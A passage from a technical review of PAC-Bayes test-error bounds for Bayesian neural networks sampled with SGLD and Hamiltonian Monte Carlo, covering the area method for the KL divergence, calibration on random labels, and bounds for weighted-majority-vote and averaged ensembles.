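Since Z₀ = 1, integrating from 0 to β shows that −ln Z_β is the area under the curve r̄ between 0 and β. The log ratio of the Gibbs posterior to the prior is −βr(θ) − ln Z_β, and averaging it over the posterior gives

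$$\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\,\|\,\pi) = \int_0^\beta \big(\bar r(\gamma)-\bar r(\beta)\big)\,d\gamma.$$

On a plot of mean training error against inverse temperature, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training error under G_γ. The second-law bound replaces this area with that of the enclosing rectangle, β(r̄(0) − r̄(β)), so it gives the same value whether the error drops early or late.

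True and random labels differ in how early the training loss drops as β grows. Suppose there are two classes and the sampling loss is the error rate itself. As β grows, Z_β approaches the prior probability that an untrained network fits every training label, and the KL divergence approaches minus the logarithm of that probability. Each network produces exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of the n training inputs, so these probabilities add up to 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of minus the logarithm over all labellings is therefore at least n ln 2. For 8,000 random labels that is 5,545 nats, which is just enough to raise the bound for a network with zero training error to one half.

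If the prior gives the true labelling a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, the KL divergence is only 400 nats and the bound is about 5%. The areas differ by a factor of 14, even though the training error is zero in both cases.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, had already seen the difference in SGLD runs on MNIST. With random labels, the network learned nothing at β below about 1,000 and started to overfit heavily once β exceeded the number of training examples. With true labels, the gap between training and test error stayed small and shrank at the highest β. They concluded that any bound that depends on the data only through β must become vacuous where the network starts to overfit random labels. The area avoids this limitation because it depends on the training errors at every temperature on the way.

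### The procedure

1. **Choose the prior and a bounded loss.** Maurer and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 5 and a log loss whose probabilities can't get too close to 0 or 1. With the ordinary log loss they had to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, because untrained networks otherwise have enormous losses.
2. **Choose a grid of inverse temperatures.** Theirs is 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, doubling up to 64,000.
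3. **Run SGLD at each β with a constant step size.** At β = 0, draws from the prior are enough. The other chains should start from the prior too. With a standard deviation of 5, β = 1,000 and η = 0.01, a chain that starts from much smaller weights needs on the order of 2.5 million steps to spread to the prior's width in directions that the data don't constrain.
4. **Record running means.** At each step the program moves the mean 1% of the way towards the current loss, so the mean mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. A second mean, which moves four times more slowly, decides when to stop. The run ends when this mean stops falling, and after 4,000 steps at the earliest.
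5. **Sum the areas.** Multiply the width of each grid interval by the mean loss at its left end, add the products, and subtract β times the mean loss at the final β. Call the result A. Because the curve never rises, using the left end can only overestimate the area.
6. **Invert the PAC-Bayes bound.** Let q be the mean error rate of the sampled networks on the training set. The bound on their mean test error is the largest p that satisfies

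$$q\ln\frac qp + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \frac{A+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. This bound is tighter than the square-root form when q is small. If B is the right side, then p ≤ q + √(2qB) + 2B, which is looser but needs no numerical search.

Maurer and colleagues report that on 8,000 MNIST images, split into digits 0–4 and 5–9, the mean training error fell from 0.50 at β = 0 to 0.17 at β = 500 and 0.10 at β = 1,000. As an example, suppose these numbers are both the sampling loss and the error rate, and δ = 0.01. The sum is 500 × 0.50 + 500 × 0.17 = 335, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.10 leaves A = 235. The logarithm adds 9.8, so B = 244.8/8,000 = 0.031. The simple formula then bounds the test error by 0.24 and the numerical inversion by 0.19. The second-law rectangle would give 400 nats instead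 of 235.

The grid is coarse here. Using the right end of each interval instead of the left gives 35 nats, so the exact area could be between 35 and 235, and the bound between 0.13 and 0.19. Most of the uncertainty comes from the interval between 0 and 500, where the error falls fastest, so an extra run or two at a small β would reduce it most.

### The missing term and the step size

SGLD samples from a distribution ρ that is only close to G_β. By the identity used in the second-law proof, the divergence from the prior, KL(ρ‖π), equals KL(ρ‖G_β) − ln Z_β − βE[r], where E[r] is the average training loss under ρ. The program can estimate the last two terms. If every run's mean loss is at least as high as that of the exact Gibbs posterior, the left-end sum overestimates −ln Z_β, so A + KL(ρ‖G_β) is a valid upper bound on KL(ρ‖π). This assumption is plausible because the loss falls during a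 run that starts from the prior, and a sampler that is too hot has too high a loss. But nobody can compute KL(ρ‖G_β) for a neural network.

Even a small sampling bias can make this term large, because every direction in weight space adds to it. In the Gaussian-mean model from earlier, the full-gradient chain had 11% too much variance. That contributes only 0.003 nats per direction, but 100,000 such directions contribute about 290 nats, more than the whole area in the illustration. The minibatch chain, with 2.2 times the correct variance, contributes 0.21 nats per direction, or about 21,000 nats over the same number of directions.

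Maurer and colleagues use a convergence theorem by Vempala and Wibisono to work out what step size a rigorous bound would need. For full-gradient Langevin steps in d dimensions, the theorem bounds KL(ρ‖G_β) in the long run by about 8ηdβR²/α. R is the largest curvature of the training loss, and α is the reciprocal of the log-Sobolev constant c. The KL divergence between the Gibbs posteriors at β and 2β is at most β·r̄(β). If the sampling error is to be smaller than this difference, the step size has to satisfy

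$$\frac{8\eta d R^2}{\alpha} < \bar r(\beta) \le 1.$$

The smallest network in the experiments has 392,500 weights. Even if R and α are both 1, which is optimistic because α gets worse as β grows, the step size η has to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The MNIST experiments used 0.01, about 30,000 times larger. Covering the same diffusion time as 4,000 steps at 0.01 would take about 125 million steps at the smaller size.

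They also prove a bound for a chain that hasn't yet converged. If the chain starts from the prior and leaves G_β unchanged, and λₜ is the fraction of its initial KL divergence from G_β that remains at time t, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\,\|\,\pi) \le \lambda_t\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + (1-\lambda_t)\int_0^\beta \bar r(\gamma)\,d\gamma.$$

At the start, λₜ = 1 and the bound is the second-law bound. As the chain converges, the bound moves towards the area under the curve. For the continuous diffusion, λₜ is at most e^(−2αt/β), so the improvement can be very slow at low temperatures.

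### Calibrating on random labels

Because the rigorous correction cannot be obtained, Maurer and colleagues estimate a correction empirically. They repeat all the runs on the same images with random labels, for which the true error rate is known to be one half, and compute the corresponding area Ā. They then find the smallest factor s for which the bound computed from sĀ is at least one half at every temperature on the grid. For the true labels, they compute the bound from sA instead of A.

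This assumes that the sampler's errors distort both areas in the same proportion. The assumption is reasonable because both data sets have the same inputs and are fitted with the same network. Maurer and colleagues also sketch an argument that it holds for Bayesian linear regression at low temperatures, where the labels affect only a constant part of the KL divergence and the rest grows with ln β.

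The second assumption, that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels, is harder to defend and has not been proved. The PAC-Bayes theorem implies that the true KL divergence on random labels must be large enough for the bound to reach one half. The calibration picks the smallest area that meets this requirement, so at the temperature that determines s, it gives a lower limit on the divergence. A valid test-error bound needs an upper limit on it, and the lower limit is also an upper limit only if the PAC-Bayes bound is tight.

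In every reported experiment, s is below 1, so calibration lowers the bound. In the illustration, the factor of 0.77 reduces A to 181 and the bound to 0.178, close to the 0.177 reported for this network. The factor was 0.75 ± 0.02 across ten random seeds, so it is stable, but this doesn't show that it is correct.

### Results on images

Maurer and colleagues tested the calibrated bounds on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), with n = 8,000 training images each. The test errors are averages over networks sampled at β = 64,000, which would be a posterior temperature of 0.125 for the log loss.

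| Data and network | Factor s | Test error | Bound at β = 64,000 | Bound at β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 1,000 units | 0.77 | 5.0% | 8.6% | 17.7% |
| MNIST, three layers of 500 units | 0.26 | 5.5% | 13.1% | 23.5% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0.08 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two layers of 1,500 units | 0.89 | 17.2% | 22.7% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, three layers of 1,000 units | 0.24 | 17.8% | 28.1% | 36.4% |
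| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.18 | 9.0% | 20.3% | 23.3% |

All six bounds at β = 64,000 are above the test error and well below one half. With random labels, the two-layer networks reached a training error of about 0.1 or less at this β, and the bound correctly stayed above one half. The bounds at β = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. A user could therefore compare architectures using short runs at high temperature, although three networks per data set are too few to establish that this works. Two networks trained on 8,000 SVHN images gave the same pattern, with factors of 0.14 and 0.17.

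The tightest bound, 3.8% for LeNet-5, is also the one that depends most on the calibration, which discards 92% of the computed area. Without the calibration factor, the bound would be about 37% if the training error was zero, or 19% if it was 1%. Partly random labels would be a harder test of the method, because the calibration is guaranteed to give a sensible answer only when all the labels are random.

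Holding out data is again a strong alternative. If a user sets aside 1,000 of the 8,000 MNIST images and the sampled networks misclassify 5.0% of them, the true error is at most 7.4% with 99% confidence. This bound is proven, is tighter than the 8.6% in the table, and needs no runs on random labels, but it leaves one eighth less data for training.

Maurer and colleagues also trained the same networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The test errors were below the SGLD bounds in all six cases, and the researchers suggest that the bounds may transfer to SGD at very low temperatures. No theorem supports this, because the bound applies to a distribution of networks whose spread comes from SGLD's injected noise.

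### Certificates from networks trained to have them

The main alternative is to train a distribution over networks so that its bound is small. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) give every weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and adjust both by gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes bound. The KL divergence between Gaussians has an exact formula, so it doesn't have to be computed as an area. They estimate the average training error from 150,000 sampled networks and add a small allowance for the sampling error. The final bound holds with 96.5% probability.

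Maurer and colleagues compare their bounds with these certificates on the full ten-class MNIST data. Their comparison does not include the last row below, for which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train the centre of the prior on half of the data and compute the certificate on the other half.

| Method | Fully connected: test error | Fully connected: bound | Convolutional: test error | Convolutional: bound |
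|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian weights, trained on the bound | 9.21% | 31.55% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| Gaussian weights, KL term given less weight | 2.93% | 55.16% | 1.54% | 36.45% |
| SGLD with the area method | 3.38% | 24.70% | 1.82% | 20.25% |
| Gaussian weights, prior trained on half the data | 2.02% | 2.79% | 1.04% | 1.55% |

SGLD has the lowest bounds among the methods whose prior doesn't depend on the data, and it gets them without losing accuracy. But the comparison is uneven, because the Gaussian certificates are proved, while the SGLD figures omit the unknown sampling error.

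The learnt prior does far better than the alternatives, but it does so by moving most of the training into the prior. For the fully connected network, the prior's centre already has a test error of 2.02%, the same as the final distribution, and the KL divergence is only 0.001 per example used in the certificate. Testing the prior's centre directly on the same 30,000 images would bound its error at about 2.3%, which is tighter than the certificate. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes the same criticism for harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, where the approach amounts to a more complicated train–test split. The objection also applies to SGLD with a prior trained on half of the data.

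### Using SGLD to choose the prior

Dziugaite and Roy wanted to learn the prior from all the data, without splitting them. Their idea is that a prior that hardly depends on any single example is almost as good as one fixed in advance. Differential privacy makes "hardly depends" precise. A random procedure is ε-private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

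One exact draw from a Gibbs posterior has this property. If the loss ranges over an interval of length Δ, replacing one example changes r(θ) by at most Δ/n, so e^(−βr) changes by a factor of at most e^(βΔ/n). The normalizing constant can change by the same factor, which gives ε = 2βΔ/n. Using such a draw as the centre of a Gaussian prior adds

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

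to the right side of the PAC-Bayes inequality, and the ln(2√n/δ) there becomes ln(4√n/δ).

In the MNIST experiment, n is 50,000 and Δ is 4. Choosing the prior's centre at β = 1,000 gives ε = 0.16 and a penalty of about 0.014. At β = n, ε would be 8 and the penalty 32, too large for the bound to be useful. The data can therefore influence the prior only at a high temperature, here a posterior temperature of about 50.

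A first SGLD run at β = 1,000 found the centre for the Gaussian prior, and a second run at a higher β used that prior. With the second β at 3,000, the test error was 12% and the bound was 21%. At 30,000, the test error was 7% and the bound 35%, and at 100,000 the test error was 6% and the bound 65%. At 300,000, the bound was vacuous.

SGLD's draw is only approximately a Gibbs draw, so it isn't exactly private. Dziugaite and Roy prove that the bound still holds, with an extra term, if the draw is close to a private one in Wasserstein distance. But they have to assume that SGLD gets that close, and the time it needs may grow exponentially with β.

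The other weakness is the estimate of the KL divergence. It relies on a value of Z_β found by averaging e^(−βr) over 100,000 networks drawn from the prior. Rare networks with very low loss dominate this average, and random draws almost never include them, so the estimated divergence is far too large. The estimate also omits the term −βE[r], because SGLD tends to overestimate the loss and subtracting too much would invalidate the bound. The area method avoids the problem with rare networks by going from the prior to the posterior in short steps, where each run only has to estimate an ordinary average loss.

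### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimates

Three years before the ICML paper, Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues used the area identity to compute test-error bounds in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023). They wanted to estimate how much tightness the Gaussian certificates lose. Because the Gibbs posterior minimizes the PAC-Bayes bound at a fixed λ, they sampled it with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and computed its KL divergence by integrating over temperatures. Their networks had between 15,742 and 118,282 weights, and they ran four chains of 5,000 samples for each temperature.

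| Data (60,000 images) | Distribution | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | Gaussian weights | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, two classes | Gibbs posterior | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| MNIST, ten classes | Gaussian weights | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| MNIST, ten classes | Gibbs posterior | 6.9% | 17.6% |

The bounds are lower for the Gibbs posterior because it fits the data much better, even though it is further from the prior. These posteriors are hot, though. Ujváry and colleagues divided the log loss by 9.2 to keep it below 1 and then set β = n, which is equivalent to a posterior temperature of about 9.

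Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has none of SGLD's permanent bias, but its samples are correlated and a finite run may not have converged, so Ujváry and colleagues computed the bound in three ways. The figures in the table come from treating a thinned set of samples as independent. A second method uses a confidence interval that is valid for long chains and gives tighter bounds. The third and most cautious method assumes only that the sampled distribution isn't much further from the Gibbs posterior than the Gaussian distribution is, and still gives bounds of 11.8% for two classes and 18.8% for ten. R̂ was very close to 1 for both weights and predictions, but on full-size MNIST some chains accepted fewer than 40% of their proposals, which suggests that the steps were too long.

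When they computed bounds for the sampling loss instead of the error rate, the Gaussian distribution usually had a lower bound than the Gibbs posterior, although the Gibbs posterior should minimize the bound. They suspect that they overestimated the Gibbs posterior's KL divergence.

They integrate with the trapezium rule, which averages the values at the two ends of each interval, and claim that it can't underestimate the area because the curve is convex, but their proof has a sign error. The curve's second derivative is the third central moment of the loss, which is negative, making the curve concave, when the distribution of losses has a long tail towards low values. In the MNIST illustration, the trapezium rule would give 135 nats instead of 235. The lower figure may well be closer to the truth, but only the left-end sum is certain to be an overestimate when the mean losses are exact.

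## Guarantees for the averaged or weighted ensemble

Most of the bounds so far limit the average error of networks drawn one at a time, called the error of the Gibbs predictor. Users of SGLD instead average their saved networks' predictions or let the networks vote. Path bounds also apply to the combined prediction, but their limit on the generalization gap is the same whether or not the members' errors cancel. A bound that reflects this cancellation has to include how often members fail on the same examples.

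### What carries over from single networks

For log loss, a bound on the members is also a bound on the ensemble. Let pₛ be the probability that network s gives to the correct label, and let the weights wₛ add up to 1. Because −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality says that on every example

$$-\ln\sum_s w_s\,p_s \;\le\; \sum_s w_s\,(-\ln p_s).$$

The ensemble's test log loss is at most the weighted average of its members' test log losses, for any choice of weights. The same holds for squared error in regression, where the difference equals the variance of the members' predictions.

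PAC-Bayes bounds need a bounded loss, and a hard cap on the log loss breaks this argument. With a cap of 4, two networks that assign probabilities of 0 and 0.03 to the correct label have losses of 4 and 3.51, which average 3.75. Their averaged probability of 0.015 has a higher loss of 4. Mixing a small uniform probability into each prediction avoids the problem. If each probability p becomes 0.99p + 0.001 in a ten-class problem, the loss is at most about 6.9 and is still convex in p.

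For error rates, there is also the bound from the first section: the weighted majority vote errs at most twice as often as the Gibbs predictor. Let Z be the total weight of the members that are wrong on a random example. If the majority vote is wrong, Z is at least 1/2, so its error rate is at most P(Z ≥ 1/2). Markov's inequality gives P(Z ≥ 1/2) ≤ 2E[Z], where E[Z] is the Gibbs predictor's error rate.

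The factor of two applies to majority votes but not to averaged probabilities, which most SGLD ensembles use to predict. For example, an ensemble might have ten networks and two classes. On every input, nine networks give the correct label a probability of 0.52 and the tenth gives it 0.05. Each network gives the low probability on a different 10% of inputs, so each has an error rate of 10%. The majority vote is always right, but the averaged probability of the correct label is 0.473, so the averaged prediction is always wrong.

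Users who average probabilities can bound the error rate with the log loss instead. When the averaged prediction is wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least ln 2. The error rate is therefore at most the ensemble's log loss divided by ln 2. The bound is loose. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sommer, Diao and colleagues, the cyclical SGLD ensemble from eight starts had a log loss of 0.258, which limits its error rate to 37%, while the measured error rate was 8.6%.

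Neither Jensen's inequality nor the factor-of-two bound shows that an ensemble beats its members. Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when all the members agree, and it compares the ensemble with the average member, not the best one. If two networks assign the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the ensemble's log loss is 0.36, which is below the members' average of 0.40 but above the better network's 0.11. The factor-of-two bound even allows the vote to be worse than its members, as in the earlier three-network example.

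*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies deep ensembles to El Niño forecasting, describes Jensen's inequality as a guarantee that an ensemble reduces risk compared with training a single model. That is right if the single model is a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. The paper adds that deep ensembles in practice tend to generalize better than any of their members, which Jensen's inequality doesn't explain.

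### The tandem loss

The 2020 paper *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, by Masegosa, Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin, bounds the vote's error by four times the average tandem loss:

$$R_{\text{vote}} \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}_{h,h'\sim\rho}\big[P(h \text{ and } h' \text{ are both wrong})\big].$$

Let h and h′ be two independent draws from the weights ρ. On a given example, Z² is the probability that both are wrong, so its average over examples is the average tandem loss. Markov's inequality applied to Z² gives P(Z² ≥ 1/4) ≤ 4E[Z²].

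Suppose ten equally weighted members are each wrong on 10% of examples, and ignore sampling error. Two members drawn at random with replacement are the same member one time in ten. The average tandem loss is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019 if the members' errors are independent, and 0.1 if all the members fail on the same examples.

| Members' errors | Twice the Gibbs error | Tandem bound | C-bound | Actual error of the vote |
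|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| Identical | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The actual error counts ties as errors. The tandem bound is tighter than the factor-two bound when the probability that a second draw is wrong, given that the first is wrong, is below one half. It guarantees that the vote is better than its average member only when this probability is below a quarter. For these ten members, that guarantee requires two different networks to both be wrong on fewer than 1.7% of examples. If errors were independent, this would happen on 1% of examples, but the errors of real networks overlap more.

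The C-bound in the table is an older result. With G for the Gibbs error and τ for the average tandem loss, it says that for G below 1/2

$$R_{\text{vote}} \le \frac{\tau - G^2}{\tau - G + \tfrac14}.$$

It is never looser than the tandem bound, and with independent errors it goes to zero as the number of members grows, while the tandem bound falls only to 4G². According to *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021), people rarely use it because both G and τ appear in the denominator, which makes it impractical to estimate from data or to minimize. Several later bounds are meant to combine its tightness with the practicality of the tandem bound. One family, in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022), is competitive with the tandem bound and sometimes tighter.

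In practice, users have to estimate the tandem loss from examples. Let τ̂ be its average on n examples, and fix a prior π over the members that doesn't depend on those examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, all weightings ρ and all λ between 0 and 2 satisfy

$$R_{\text{vote}} \le 4\left(\frac{\hat\tau}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)\,n}\right).$$

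With 5,000 examples, equal weights, a uniform prior and δ = 0.05, the bound for ten independent members rises from 0.076 to 0.114.

The n examples usually have to come from outside the training set, because a prior over a list of trained networks depends on the data that trained them. Letting ρ be the whole distribution that SGLD samples from, with the Gaussian prior as π, avoids this problem. But the KL divergence is then counted twice, on top of the factor of four. At β = 0.03n, with two classes, the second-law bound of Harel and colleagues on the KL divergence is 0.021 nats per example. With that value, the tandem bound is at least 0.33, even if no two networks misclassify the same training example.

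### The case against posterior samples

Minimizing a bound on the Gibbs error is a bad way to choose weights. That error is a weighted average, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the best member. Masegosa and colleagues found that this usually worsened the test error of random forests, while minimizing the tandem bound usually did not. Hauptvogel and Igel applied the tandem method to neural networks in 2024 and used it to argue against Bayesian ensembles. (Igel is an author of both papers.)

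The first argument uses the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed model whose weights are identifiable, meaning that different weights give different functions. It also assumes that the Fisher information I(w*), roughly the curvature of the expected log loss at the best weights w*, is invertible, and that the prior density at w* is positive. As n grows, the posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred at the maximum-likelihood weights with covariance I(w*)⁻¹/n.

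Averaging posterior samples then barely helps. In the Gaussian-mean model from earlier, averaging all the draws instead of using one reduces the expected squared error by 0.01 with 100 observations and by 0.0001 with 10,000.

Their second argument doesn't depend on large n. Bayes' rule weights each network by how well it explains the data on its own, but the value of an ensemble member depends on the others. A mediocre network may be useful if it is right where the rest are wrong, and a network that repeats another's mistakes adds nothing. An ensemble of networks is also usually not a network of the same architecture, so the best ensemble can be better than the best single network, while the posterior concentrates on the best single network. Hauptvogel and Igel point out that one could instead apply Bayes' rule to whole ensembles, as Monteith and co-workers did in 2011, but this multiplies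 the number of parameters to sample by the number of ensemble members.

They propose training a deep ensemble in the usual way and then fitting the weight given to each member by minimizing the tandem bound on held-out data. Because the bound holds for all weightings at once, it remains valid for the fitted one. They used half of each test set as the held-out data and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

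The table shows accuracy for ensembles of 8 to 40 fully trained networks on four data sets. EyePACS contains retinal photographs graded by the severity of diabetic eye disease. The last two columns show the accuracy that the tandem bound guarantees for the majority vote with 95% confidence. On the image data sets, those guarantees are for ensembles that also include checkpoints from earlier in training.

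| Data and network | Single network | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Bayesian reference | Guarantee, equal weights | Guarantee, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN-LSTM | 85.3% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.6% | 42.5% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 55.9% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28-10 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 79.4% | 83.3% |
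| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-10 | 79.8% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 27.7% |
| EyePACS, ResNet50 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The equal-weight ensembles match or slightly beat the Bayesian references in every case, and on CIFAR-100 with ResNet110 they are 1.3 points better. This is decent evidence that elaborate samplers don't improve accuracy over a plain deep ensemble. However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the references come from other groups' papers, with different training code and ensembles of 5 to 27 members. The table also reports only accuracy, and Hauptvogel and Igel accept that Bayesian ensembles improve a network's uncertainty estimates.

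The comparison also doesn't test the posterior at T = 1. The 93.6% on CIFAR-10 comes from the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues, which reached only about 88% at T = 1, so the higher figure must come from a cold posterior. Hauptvogel and Igel suggest that missing error cancellation may help explain cold posteriors. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments, because cooling improved the ensemble even though it makes the members more alike.

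Fitting the weights changed the accuracy of these ensembles by at most 0.1 points. It mattered more when the ensemble included earlier checkpoints from each training run, some of them poor. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, five checkpoints per run and equal weights gave 78.0%, and fitted weights restored the accuracy to 79.3%. On IMDB, eight runs with a cyclical learning rate reached 74.1% when only the last network of each run was used. With ten snapshots per run and fitted weights, they reached 87.4% in 400 total epochs, compared with 500 for the Bayesian reference.

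An SGLD chain also produces an ensemble of many networks of uneven quality from one run, so the method should suit it. The computation is small. For 800 saved networks and 5,000 held-out images, all the tandem losses come from multiplying an 800 × 5,000 table of zeros and ones by its transpose.

The fitted bounds give weak guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet20 ensemble has a guaranteed accuracy of 74.3% and a measured accuracy of 93.8%. If the ensemble weights had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality on the same 5,000 held-out images would have guaranteed about 92%. A user who wants fitted weights can fit them on 2,500 images and test on the other 2,500, which guarantees an accuracy 2.4 points below the test result. The tandem bound is more useful as an objective for choosing weights than as a guarantee. It does not prove that the ensemble beats a single network in any row of the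 table.

### Whether the theorem applies to large networks

Large networks violate the assumptions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) works this out for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If such a network has more hidden units than it needs, it can split one unit into several copies without changing its output. The copies' input and output weights are the original's multiplied by √c₁, √c₂ and so on, where the c's add up to 1, so each copy contributes its share c of the original output. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so every split has the same density under a Gaussian prior.

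The equally good weights therefore form a continuous surface, the Fisher information is singular, and the posterior over the weights doesn't shrink to a point no matter how much data there is. But this spread in the weights doesn't make the ensemble's predictions diverse, because every network on that surface computes the same function. Rügamer proves that if the posterior concentrates on weights that all give the same function, the variance of the predictions vanishes even though the weights stay spread out. For a fixed network and unlimited data, Hauptvogel and Igel's conclusion about predictions can hold even where the theorem they cite does not.

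For a finite training set, however, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian approximation around a good solution. In this approximation, the posterior keeps the prior's full variance along directions that leave the predictions on the training inputs unchanged. Some of those directions may still change predictions on new inputs, which would give the ensemble useful diversity.

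Their experiments on the airfoil regression data and on FashionMNIST fit this. The log predictive density improved as they added chains and levelled off after about 10 to 20, so the first dozen or so chains must have made different predictions.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, study two-layer regression networks whose inner weights take values from a finite set, which makes the posterior predictive an exact mixture of Gaussians. They built 1,000 settings of the inner weights designed to fit the training data equally well, and many of these predicted different values at a new input. When the input dimension, network width and number of examples grew in proportion, the predictive distribution did not contract, and its variance rose.

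That prior favours settings chosen for their fit, so no practitioner would use it. The results were mixed when 200,000 random settings were used instead. Larger problems tended to have fewer important components, which Fisher and Marzouk read as a sign of contraction. They caution, however, that larger problems would also need more settings to cover the weight space.

Direct measurements are stronger evidence than either limit. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Kim and colleagues, averaging the predictions of ten networks from the accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run more than halved the log loss. Samples from a posterior at T = 1 therefore differed a great deal on a realistic problem, which contradicts Hauptvogel and Igel's expectation that the members behave much alike at finite n. Sommer and Rügamer's airfoil test, in which one chain matched 35 separately trained networks, supports the same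 conclusion.

At a constant step size, minibatch noise also keeps the samples from ordinary SGLD spread out as n grows, even when the exact posterior contracts. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) raises a similar issue for graph networks with a Bayesian output layer. The theorem describes the exact posterior of a model specified in advance, but these networks combine an approximate posterior with features learned from the same data.

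None of this answers Hauptvogel and Igel's second argument. However diverse the samples are, posterior weights still ignore which errors cancel.

### Averages that are provably good

If the model and the prior are correct, the posterior average has lower expected squared error than a single sampled network. Given the data, the true weights are a draw from the posterior, so a sampled network and the true one are two independent draws. Let v be the posterior variance of a prediction. The two networks' predictions then differ by 2v in mean square. The posterior mean differs from the truth by only v, and an average of K independent draws by v(1 + 1/K), so ten draws get most of the benefit.

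*Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (Goyal, Rongali and colleagues, April 2026) turned this into a guarantee for an algorithm called Langevin gradient descent. The algorithm runs the unadjusted Langevin algorithm with full gradients, discards a burn-in, and averages the predictions of the remaining iterates.

For regression with squared error, the averaged prediction at any given input is within ε of the Bayes-optimal one with high probability, and the same holds for each averaged class probability in classification. The Bayes-optimal prediction has the lowest expected loss over problems drawn from the prior, so the theorem bounds the average loss over many tasks, not the test error on one data set.

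The theorem requires the loss to be convex in the weights, the regularizer to be strongly convex and equal to the negative log density of the true prior, and the model to be correctly specified. For regression, the squared error also needs a factor of ½ that the theorem's statement omits. Without it, the chain samples a posterior that counts every example twice. With Gaussian noise the targets can take any value, and squared error is convex for every target only if the model is linear in its weights. The averaged prediction then equals the prediction of one model with the averaged weights, so there is no need to store an ensemble. In logistic regression, however, averaging the probabilities gives a predictor that no single logistic model can represent.

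Ignoring constants, the step size has to be about ε²/d for a model with d weights, and the number of steps to average is about d·ln(1/δ)/ε⁴. With ten weights, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300,000 steps, and halving ε multiplies the number by 16. In experiments on synthetic linear and logistic regression with few examples, the method did much better than gradient descent without regularization. For a prior whose mean and mode differ, it also did better than gradient descent with the ideal regularizer, which finds the mode of the posterior.

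Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, do cover non-convex networks, but they bound a different quantity. They write a two-layer network as the average of N neurons and train it with noisy gradient descent at noise level λ. As N goes to infinity, the neurons behave like independent draws from one optimal distribution, and the network approaches a fixed limiting function. Their ensemble merges M independently trained networks into one network of MN neurons.

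With neuron outputs between −R and R, small steps and long training, the mean squared distance from the limiting function at any input is at most

$$R^2\left(\frac{4}{MN} + \frac{8\sqrt{c}}{M} + 2c\right), \qquad c = \frac{B}{\lambda N},$$

where B depends on the smoothness of the loss. For N = 1,000, λ = 0.1, R = 1 and B = 0.5, the bound is 0.067 for ten networks and 0.016 for a hundred. Their bound for a single network is 0.57. The last term doesn't depend on M, so more networks can't bring the bound below 0.01 unless they are also wider.

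This guarantees only that averaging reduces the error due to finite width. If the limiting function has a high test error, so will the merged network, because it is close to that function. The training time is also a problem. For λ = 0.1, a weight penalty of 0.1 and gradients of at most 1, their estimate of the convergence rate gives a time scale of about 10³⁴. They say that an exponential slowdown at low noise is unavoidable in general.

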